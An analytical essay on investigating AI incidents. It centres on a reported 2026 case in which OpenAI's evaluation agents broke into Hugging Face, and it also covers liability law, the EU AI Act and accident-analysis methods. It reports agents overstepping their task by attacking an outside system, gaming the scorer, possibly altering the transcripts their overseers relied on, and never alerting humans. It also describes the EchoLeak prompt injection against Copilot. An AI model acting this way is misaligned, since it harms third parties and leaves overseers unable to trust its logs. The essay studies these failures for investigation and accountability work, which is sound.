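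OpenAI states in its technical report that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if OpenAI keeps several sets of logs or if they refer to different attempts, but neither report settles the matter. The question is important because nearly everything else in both investigations rests on transcripts, which the AI under investigation may have altered. Crash investigators sometimes have to work with damaged flight recorders, but they don't have this problem.

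Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages, but it missed a large amount of data in one early figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and its reports tended to favour the agent they described. The investigators disclose these problems and say they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They are probably right that the work would have been impossible in six days without AI. A model from another company would have been a better choice for at least a sample of the judgements, since it would have had less in common with the agents under investigation.

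They also could not run the main research model, which ruled out methods that depend on restarting an agent. In one case from OpenAI's report, an agent hesitated to attack Hugging Face because the task did not cover it, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents adopting one another's goals. The natural test would be to resample the first agent's run from just before that message, with and without it. OpenAI had good reason to lock the model away, but it encrypted the weights rather than destroying them, so someone could still run this test in a sealed environment.

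### Solutions or the scorer

The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so they could get a passing score on tasks they could not solve.

Their evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled every motive each agent had mentioned, then picked a main one.

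| Motive | Agents that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared tools or passwords | 66 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. Choosing one main motive for each agent also leaves a lot out. In the table, 97 of the 100 agents mentioned one of the top two motives and 89 mentioned the other, so at least 86 must have mentioned both.

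OpenAI's own report still contains a good reason to prefer the investigators' version. Most of the agents on the board had little use for an answer key, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its answers and already had the expected one for their task. They kept going because the published paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

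OpenAI's description may fit the beginning of the attack better than its peak. The agent that first asked others for Hugging Face passwords wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, which is close to looking up solutions. The 100 agents in the sample came after the attack was under way, and some of them wrote little more than that they hoped to find something useful.

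The right repair depends on what the agents wanted. Keeping solutions off the internet could protect OpenAI's evaluations if the agents wanted solutions, but it would not help if they wanted to understand the scorer. In that case, they might have attacked any system that seemed to hold information about it. Both reports support the broader statement that the agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as instructed. That statement would be safer to put in a finding, and it leads to a repair that OpenAI has already begun, rewarding agents for stopping and reporting that a task is broken.

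It is hard to call the attack a simple mistake, because many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few withdrew for that reason. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

### METR's proposal and the terms of access

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR had set out what it thinks such an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log every case of an agent acting against its users' intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR wants investigators to establish what happened and what motives lay behind it, trace those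 motives to particular training runs, and assess whether the planned fixes would remove them. It expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to get the basic facts out first. The August investigation was one of these narrower inquiries.

| What METR proposed | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
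| Complete transcripts or environments | Transcripts covering a little over 90 per cent of the message board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| Training again without parts of the data | Nothing |

Only the work in the last two rows could turn OpenAI's correlations about training into evidence of cause, and for now no one but OpenAI can do it.

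Critics objected to the terms, which let OpenAI strike any non-public information from the report. One complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive conditions and then taken full credit for having an independent investigation. This critic wanted investigators to have editorial independence and access like the NTSB's, and thought the law should compel companies to allow this if they refuse. The actual redactions look fairly mild. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty verbatim passages of reasoning, so they paraphrased the others. They write that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they say so.

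More worryingly, the investigators admit in a footnote that some of their judgement calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions were affected by concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and they stand by their conclusions. But investigators who depend on being invited back have a reason to be gentle. The NTSB doesn't have that reason, because the law requires it to investigate whether or not an airline wants it to.

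METR's other work raises similar problems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could at least tell readers about the redactions, which lets them discount the conclusions.

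Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four comparable cases, in which Claude gained access to other organisations' real systems during security evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, so misinformation is a much more plausible cause there than at OpenAI. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, in a set that the search had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR does not appear to have published an investigation of these incidents by early December 2026.

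### "Rogue" agents and the people who ran them

On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the OpenAI incident at a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Painter, 2026). In November Nguyen and colleagues argued that calling agents "rogue" hides the decisions of managers.

OpenAI's own account gives them plenty of support. People at OpenAI chose to train a model to be unusually persistent, give many agents the same login to a shared service, set them tasks that no model had ever solved, and let some of them run for days. They also chose to leave monitoring off, let a run continue after the alarm of 27 June, and restart the evaluations on 7 July. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, so "rogue" is also misleading because it suggests that only a few agents misbehaved.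 When nearly every agent in a situation does the same thing, the situation and the training are better places to look for a cause than the individual agent.

The models' behaviour still needs an explanation, and the argument is too strong if it implies otherwise. Impossible tasks and poor supervision would have done little harm if the models had stopped and reported that they could not finish. OpenAI could correct every decision on that list and still have a model that attacks outside systems when it gets stuck, and other people might one day run that model with less care.

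Neither investigation, however, fully examined OpenAI's decisions, a gap that Nguyen and colleagues would expect. Those decisions were outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed to. OpenAI's technical report covers only technical lessons and leaves the company's handling of such incidents to a separate review. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a blog post, criticizes OpenAI for showing little self-reflection about its decision making and safety culture. The criticism seems fair. OpenAI reports that responders saw no need to stop the run on 27 June, but does not say what they knew about the May sightings, who could have overruled them, or what the consequences of stopping would have been. Interviews with the people who were on call would be enough to answer those questions, without access to weights or training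 data.

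## Malfunction or working as trained: what counts as a defect

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the models behind them were running normally. No damaged files or calculation errors have been reported. People may still want to say that the models malfunctioned, and both product liability law and the EU's AI Act rely on the concept of malfunction. Whether it applies here depends on what the models were supposed to do, which nobody has written down in enough detail.

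### What a malfunction would be

A malfunction is a failure to work as intended. If an altimeter's specification allows an error of 50 feet and it reads 100 feet too high, it has malfunctioned. A language model has no such specification for each output, because its developers can't list the right answer to every input. If the refund agent gives "approve" a probability of 8 per cent and the sampler picks it, the weights and the sampler have worked the same way as when the agent correctly refuses.

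Some parts of an AI system can malfunction in the ordinary sense. In 2025, a bug in Anthropic's serving code sometimes left out the most probable token. This was clearly a malfunction, because the engineers meant the code to keep that token. A weights file that lost data during copying would be another example.

What training rewarded can't serve as the missing standard for the intended function, because training can reward behavior the developer doesn't want. One of OpenAI's agents earned a high reward by copying a program it was supposed to recreate, so by that standard it worked as intended. Many of the failures that people most want explained involve this mismatch.

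A developer could also specify a rate, such as at most one unauthorised refund in 10,000 requests. A system that handles 2 million requests a month could then pay out 200 unauthorised refunds in that month and still meet its specification. Investigators can use a rate to determine whether a system is defective, but not whether any single output is.

### Four yardsticks for one refund

Suppose the agent pays the $480 in 8 per cent of runs. (The figures for the agent and its rivals are again invented.) An investigator who wants to call this a defect can choose from at least four standards, which lead to different conclusions.

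Several developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, ranks the instructions of the company that deploys a model above those of its users. The payment departed from that standard, because the retailer had set a $100 limit and a customer's story doesn't override it. This is less clear if the retailer also told the agent in its prompt to honour colleagues' promises "within reason". A larger problem is that the developer sets its own standard, so a company that promises less will have fewer defects. Such a document also covers only the model, not the retailer's outdated returns page or the missing check in the refund tool.

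Another standard is the safety that users may reasonably expect. The customer presumably benefited from the failure, so the relevant user is the retailer, whose expectations depend on what the supplier told it. A retailer could reasonably expect more from an agent advertised as one that "follows your refund policy" than from one sold with advice to put limits on every payment. Expectations also change with experience, so if everyone learns that chatbots can be persuaded to break their rules, the same behaviour may stop counting as a defect even though the losses continue.

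An investigator could instead compare the agent with rival models or with the retailer's trained staff. The agent is ordinary if other models pay in 5 to 12 per cent of runs, but poor if staff pay in 1 per cent of such cases. Comparison with rivals fails when a whole industry is careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. The court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried reliable radios at the time. Comparison with staff has a different weakness, since a story that fools one employee may not fool the next, whereas a wording that works on the agent can work for everyone who copies it.

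The last standard is whether a safer design was feasible. A check in the refund tool might take an engineer an afternoon, and it would stop every unauthorised payment without affecting valid ones, so the tool was defective. Whether the model was defective is less clear. Suppose retraining would cut wrongful payments from 8 to 1 per cent of improper requests, but would also make the agent refer an extra 8 per cent of valid requests to staff. If the agent receives 1,000 improper requests a month, averaging $400 each, retraining would save $28,000 a month. If it also receives 100,000 valid requests and each referral costs $5, the extra staff time would cost $40,000. On those figures the model is not defective, though it would be with fewer than 70,000 valid requests a month.

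| Yardstick | Verdict on the refund | What the investigator has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's document | The model departed from it, unless the prompt allowed the payment | What the document requires and what the model was told |
| Expected safety | Depends on how the supplier described the agent | What buyers could reasonably believe |
| Comparable systems or people | Ordinary for a model, poor for a trained employee | Failure rates on the same requests |
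| Feasible safer design | The refund tool was defective, the model probably not | That the change would have worked and was worth its cost |

The feasible design is the best of the four yardsticks for preventing accidents, because it leads directly to a repair and an investigator can test it by rerunning the agent. Its weakness is that a better design, like a missing control in CAST, is easy to imagine in hindsight. Each yardstick is also a norm, and people use such norms to pick "the" cause from many, so a report that calls an agent defective should name the yardstick it used.

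### Three kinds of defect in American law

Product liability law involves a choice among the same standards. It mostly doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the retailer would have to recover the $480 under its contract with the supplier. Suppose instead that the agent tells a customer to clean the coffee machine with bleach and vinegar, which produce chlorine gas when mixed, and the customer ends up in hospital.

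The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that courts may adopt or reject, lists three kinds of defect in section 2 of its volume on products. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. The classic case is a single bottle with a crack in the glass. Every user of the agent gets the same weights, so this customer did not get a faulty copy. The customer's lawyer might reply that the product is the answer, not the model, and that this answer was the cracked bottle. That argument has some appeal, because such answers are rare and nobody wanted them, but the answer had no intended design to depart from, as the bottle did. Anthropic's token bug fits this category much better.

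Under the fourth yardstick, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Reruns can supply much of the proof. If the agent gives the bleach advice in 1 of 1,000 runs, and a cheap filter for dangerous mixtures cuts that to 1 in 50,000, the customer has a good claim. Tian and Pearl's bound implies that the filter would have stopped at least 98 per cent of such answers.

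The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning. The investigator has to show that a reasonable warning would have reduced the risk, and that this customer would have read and followed it. The investigator can't replay the event to see how the customer would have responded to a warning, so the evidence on that point will usually be testimony.

Under the rule in Section 3, often called the malfunction doctrine, a court may infer that a defect caused the harm without proof of a specific defect. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have resulted solely from other causes. For example, if the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, the owner doesn't have to find the faulty part.

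The inference works for brakes because sound brakes almost never fail. Suppose 1 new car in 1,000 has defective brakes, which fail on 1 drive in 100, while sound ones fail on 1 in 10 million. Then about 99 per cent of brake failures come from defective brakes. Now suppose 1 chatbot in 10 is defective by the design test and gives dangerous cleaning advice in 1 of 1,000 answers, and the others do so in 1 of 10,000. If all the chatbots give the same number of answers, only about 53 per cent of the dangerous answers come from defective ones. That is just above a civil court's threshold of 50 per cent but below the ATSB's threshold of 66 per cent. The investigator also has to rule out other causes, such as a bad page in the retailer's files or a user who worked hard to get the advice.

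States differ on which standard they apply. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California has given plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. The plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or can show that its design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That trade-off was hard to settle for the refund agent, and the second route shifts the burden of proof on it to the manufacturer, which is the party that can run the tests.

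### Chatbots in American courts

A court can apply these tests only if it accepts that a chatbot is a product and not a service or a form of speech. The best-known ruling on this question came from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily for months.

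The *Garcia* court noted that judges generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, but that some do treat the medium carrying them as one. In an earlier Florida case, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the Lyft app had distracted the driver, and the court accepted the app as a product because the claim concerned its design and not any idea expressed in it. The *Garcia* court likewise treated Character.AI as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. It was also "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

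Age checks are easy to separate from what a chatbot writes, but Garcia also complained that the company had programmed its characters to use human mannerisms, a design choice that exists only in the characters' words. Much of a language model's design is like this, because the rewards used in training affect users only through what the model writes. An investigator could separate design from output better with an experiment than with a legal category, by rerunning the conversations without the mannerisms and measuring whether the characters still responded to talk of suicide in the same way.

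The ruling also did not decide causation. The court wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but it did not test this but-for claim, because at this stage a judge has to take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records that the court refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). As the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), the settlement came before the court reached the merits, so nobody had to prove a defect or a cause.

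Both questions are now before other courts. In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and adds that outputs nobody specifically programmed may not fit the tests for design defects. That worry seems overstated, because a court can still ask whether a different design would have prevented the output, just as it can ask whether different tyres would have prevented a skid.

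The parents in one of these cases, *Raine*, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This consumer-expectations test may be hard to apply, since the California Supreme Court has reserved it for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. People have everyday experience of conversation, but much less of how a chatbot behaves after months of conversation.

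Developers still argue that the tests don't apply. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google, in a case over another suicide, argued that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuited to product liability. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In April 2026, a federal judge in California let another suit over deaths linked to ChatGPT go ahead, but Courthouse News shows that the ruling concerned an overlapping state case, not whether ChatGPT was defective. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the San Francisco families were still fighting their cases on 1 December.

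Some plaintiffs avoid the question of defect. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Their claims depend on what OpenAI told the public. In July a court refused to dismiss a defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). A defamation plaintiff has to prove that a statement was false and that the company was at fault, but does not have to show how a good model would have answered.

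### Software and learning under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, and its preamble counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May changed this from 9 December). The 1985 directive still governs older products. Under the new directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. The directive would therefore cover the bleach advice but not the $480 refund.

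Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is the second yardstick, but courts must also weigh circumstances that partly overlap with the others. These include the product's design, its foreseeable use, its foreseeable interaction with other products, and the effect of any ability to continue to learn after sale. Continued learning is less relevant to most language models, because their weights are fixed while in use, but it would matter more for an agent that keeps a memory of past conversations. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a safety filter is, any failure to do so counts towards a defect.

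Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They can't do so if the cause was software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these were within their control. A developer that changes its model every few weeks therefore can't escape liability by showing that one of its updates introduced the defect after release. It could still argue that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but this will be hard to argue when the failure shows up in a few thousand reruns.

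The maker of a component escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The developer of the model behind the bleach advice could argue that the retailer's prompt caused the defect. To prove it, the developer would want to run the same model with other prompts and show that the advice disappears, as in the experiments that divide a failure among a system's parts.

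### When a court presumes the cause

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive eases this burden with five presumptions, each of which the defendant may rebut.

| What has happened or been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it was required to hand over | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
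| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable or ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The directive doesn't define "malfunction", so the third row raises the original puzzle again. Most people would call the bleach advice an obvious malfunction, even though the software calculated it in the normal way. The last row seems written for AI, since the preamble's examples of excessive difficulty include having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The customer must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Rerunning the model could help with that if the customer can get access to it.

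These rules are fair to injured people, who can't inspect a developer's servers. But a presumption only settles who bears the loss when the facts are uncertain. If a developer refuses to hand over its logs, the court presumes a defect, because otherwise companies would benefit from hiding evidence. An engineer who reads the judgment still won't know whether to repair the model, the prompt or the retailer's files.

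A presumption of causation can also be wrong in most of the cases it covers. Suppose a court decides that users may expect dangerous advice in at most 1 in 10,000 answers, and a chatbot gives it in 1.5 in 10,000. The chatbot is defective and the injuries are typical of the defect, so the court presumes that the defect caused every victim's injury. But if the extra failures come on top of those a non-defective chatbot would have had, the defect caused only a third of the injuries, and nobody can tell which ones. The developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that any given injury would probably have happened anyway. If courts accepted that argument, no victim would be compensated, including the third whom the defect harmed.

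Courts also don't need a complete list of causes. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. A judge can therefore find a manufacturer liable without deciding how much the retailer's careless prompt mattered, but an investigator trying to prevent the next injury would want to know that. A judge also has to rule for one side even when an investigator would report the cause as undetermined. U.S. law keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits, and investigators should be similarly careful about treating a judgment as evidence of what happened inside a machine. The documents and test results that the parties disclosed may be excellent evidence, but a legal presumption is not additional evidence.

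### Incidents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with safety and reporting, not compensation. Under Article 3, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system counts as serious if it results, even indirectly, in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, nobody has to decide whether the system malfunctioned before reporting an incident.

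Including indirect results makes the causal wording broad. Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls gives a heart attack a low priority, a dispatcher accepts the ranking, and the patient dies because the ambulance comes late. The death would probably still count, even though the system contributed to it through a human decision.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as the provider has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, when suspicion of a link is enough, and 2 days for widespread breaches or disrupted infrastructure. The threshold for reporting is lower than for a finding of cause, so a large number of reports would not show that AI systems had caused many accidents. The lower threshold is right,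 because an authority that waited for proof would hear about most incidents too late.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the main rules for those systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring or emergency calls, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Until then, Article 73's reporting duty will probably have little to apply to. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Neither duty would cover an ordinary retailer's refund agent.

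Article 73 also protects the evidence. After an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for the revert test, because an engineer who restores last week's prompt to see whether the failures stop has altered the system under investigation.

Software, unlike a crashed aircraft, can be copied, so preserving the evidence conflicts less with stopping the harm. A provider can copy the weights, prompts, settings and files within hours, tell the authority, and repair the live system while investigators work on the copy. The copy won't include anything the provider didn't record. The Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, generally kept for at least six months, but it doesn't specifically require them to include the state of the random number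 generator, which an investigator would need to reproduce a particular failure exactly.

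## The same AI failure reported in four formats

Two investigators given the same copy of a failed system, with the same logs and interviews, can still write quite different reports. The difference comes partly from the accident model each uses and partly from choices the model leaves to the investigator. Safety researchers have measured both effects in studies of conventional accidents, and some have begun to apply the same methods to AI.

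### What changes when the method changes

In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter used STAMP, AcciMap and HFACS to analyse the drowning of six students and their teacher on a guided walk through the Mangatepopo gorge in New Zealand. Rasmussen's AcciMap places factors on levels from government down to equipment and joins them with arrows. HFACS is an aviation checklist that sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and organisational influences. The three outputs differed significantly, and Salmon and colleagues recommended a modified AcciMap with a fixed list of failure types for each field.

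A 2007 derailment at Grayrigg in northern England helps to explain such differences. A set of points had come apart under passing trains, five days after a manager forgot to inspect them. On an AcciMap, the forgotten inspection is a box, with arrows leading to it from the rules that limited access to the track. In a CAST analysis, the manager is treated as a controller, and the investigator asks what feedback would have revealed the omission. This leads to the maintenance records, where someone had wrongly entered the inspection as done. Both accounts are true, but they may lead to different recommendations, an effect safety researchers call "what you look for is what you find". An investigator using the AcciMap may recommend better track access, and one using the CAST analysis may recommend better record keeping.

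### How far analysts agree

Analysts also disagree when they use the same method. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) cites an earlier comparison of four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Analysts who used CAST agreed on 65 per cent of the causal factors, and those who used AcciMap on 38 per cent. The overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 per cent.

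In a later, larger experiment in the 2023 study, thirty safety practitioners and researchers used AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet to analyse the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They repeated the analysis four weeks later. The organisers supplied the contributing factors, so participants only had to place each one in the model and then classify it or connect it to others. Ten experienced participants made the same choices as one another 57 per cent of the time with CAST and 42 per cent with the other two methods. The organisers had set 80 per cent as the acceptable level.

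Participants agreed with their own earlier analysis only 54 to 56 per cent of the time, so much of the disagreement can't come from different training or opinions. The methods leave open choices that the same person makes differently a month later.

Agreement was worst on the arrows, which are what an AcciMap adds to a list of factors. Two analysts drew the same connections 27 per cent of the time, and one analyst repeated their own connections 36 per cent of the time. In a healthcare study the paper also cites, three teams drew 15, 21 and 31 links for the same case, and they agreed more on front-line factors than on organisational ones.

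These figures probably understate what a professional team could do. Participants had an hour per method, and only two of the thirty reported more than a low level of expertise in CAST. CAST's lead over AcciMap may also be partly due to its users having 17 factors to place, while AcciMap's users had 37. But the task was easier than a real investigation in one important way, because participants did not have to find the factors. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared analyses using the same three methods to an expert's and also found the match unsatisfactory.

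With an AI system, analysts can sometimes settle a disputed arrow by rerunning the system with and without the factors that it joins.

### People and models as coders

People who classify AI incidents for databases make a simpler judgement by picking categories from a list. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two experts independently classified ten incidents from press reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels.

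MIT also tested eight language models against the labels the experts settled on after discussion. Four did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. With clearer instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' level of agreement with each other on all five classifications. However, MIT wrote those instructions after studying the models' errors on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for new ones. MIT plans to set some incidents aside to check this.

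The comparison also favours the models. Suppose each expert independently picks the right one of two labels 80 per cent of the time. The experts will agree in $0.8^2+0.2^2=68$ per cent of cases. If their discussion always reaches the right label, a model as good as one expert will match that label 80 per cent of the time and will seem to beat the experts by 12 points.

Every model did well on MIT's causal labels, but these record only such things as the stage of the AI's life in which the harm arose and whether anyone intended it, so agreement on the labels does not show agreement on a cause. Opus 4.6 gave the same label on repeated runs 94 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 69 per cent of the time, but a model can repeat a wrong label.

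Models can also attempt a full analysis. *Air Accident Analysis with AI* (Fowler, Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior, 2025) describes using ChatGPT 3.5 to apply CAST to a 1990 British Airways accident. The model left air traffic control out of the control structure, and on a later attempt placed it under the aircraft crew's authority. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and current models would probably avoid such a mistake. The trial was also easy, because the official report had already settled the causes.

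### Factors and control structures for AI

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the factor list to agents and sorts causes into three groups. System factors are things that developers build in, such as training data, rewards, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors arise in the particular situation, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled its task, such as overlooking an input, misunderstanding it, making a bad choice or carrying out an action wrongly. The term "cognitive" does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

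Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could extract confidential data. Public information is enough to identify a system factor (the scaffolding did not filter out the instructions) and a contextual factor (the email), but not the cognitive error. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues list records that could help settle this, including the complete inputs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences. This list is the framework's main strength, because investigators can use it to request records before someone deletes them. The framework produces hypotheses, which investigators still have to test and weigh by other means.

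Walsh and Schulker of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute found that 100 AI incidents involved only 7 kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard, none of them specific to AI (*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, 2025). They then applied CAST to one of the incidents, in which a health system used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The health system automatically enrolled everyone above the 97th percentile of risk and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Engineers had trained the algorithm to predict insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

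Nothing in the algorithm had broken. Walsh and Schulker traced the loss to engineers who knew little about the medical context, administrators who approved a system they could not inspect, and a lack of feedback to either group about who was getting in. They recommended predicting something closer to need, such as the number of active chronic conditions. They also warned that giving doctors the final decision would help only if they did not share the algorithm's bias. A finding that the algorithm was biased would have been true but much less informative. A language model would be harder to analyse this way, because in the health case the engineers had written down what the algorithm was to predict.

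STPA, the companion method for finding hazards in advance, has a similar use. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) uses it to tabulate ways people could lose control of an AI system. For example, a human controller may react too slowly or misjudge the system's goals. The paper cites work by Simon Mylius in which STPA identified causes that less structured methods can miss. Its table covers a person supervising a process that contains an AI, but leaves out AI controllers, groups of interacting agents and the managers above the supervisor. The July 2026 incident involved all three, so an investigator would have to extend the table considerably to cover it.

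A learned controller causes a more basic difficulty for STAMP, which gives every controller a process model. An investigator can find a thermostat's process model in its design and can ask a human operator what they believed. An agent's process model depends on its weights and all the text it has processed, and investigators can't read it directly. The evidence for it is indirect and can conflict, as when Mythos 5's reasoning and its answers under questioning differed on whether its target was a real person.

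A STAMP diagram also separates a controller's process model, meaning its beliefs about the system it controls, from how it chooses an action. In a language model the same weights produce both, so an investigator may not be able to tell whether an agent had false beliefs or ignored true ones. It is probably best to enter the agent's process model as a hypothesis, note the experiment that supports it, and leave the entry blank if no experiment does.

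### Four reports on the July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good case for comparing formats, because both published investigations describe many causes. The four versions here are illustrations based on those investigations and not the findings of any official body. A single probable cause might read:

> The probable cause of the break-in was OpenAI's decision to restart its security evaluations on 7 July 2026 before it understood how its agents were communicating.

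A list of factors needs a rule for ranking them. This one ranks each factor by how confident an investigator could be that the attack would not have happened without it:

1. Agents that could not solve their tasks sought a passing score by means outside those tasks.
2. OpenAI restarted the evaluations before it understood the agents' communication.
3. The agents ran without the production system prompt and harness.
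4. Responders let an evaluation run continue after the alarm of 27 June.
5. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.
6. No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning.
7. Training may have rewarded cheating.

The Swiss cheese model turns much the same material into layers and holes.

| Layer | Hole |
|---|---|
| Task design | Many tasks were beyond any OpenAI model |
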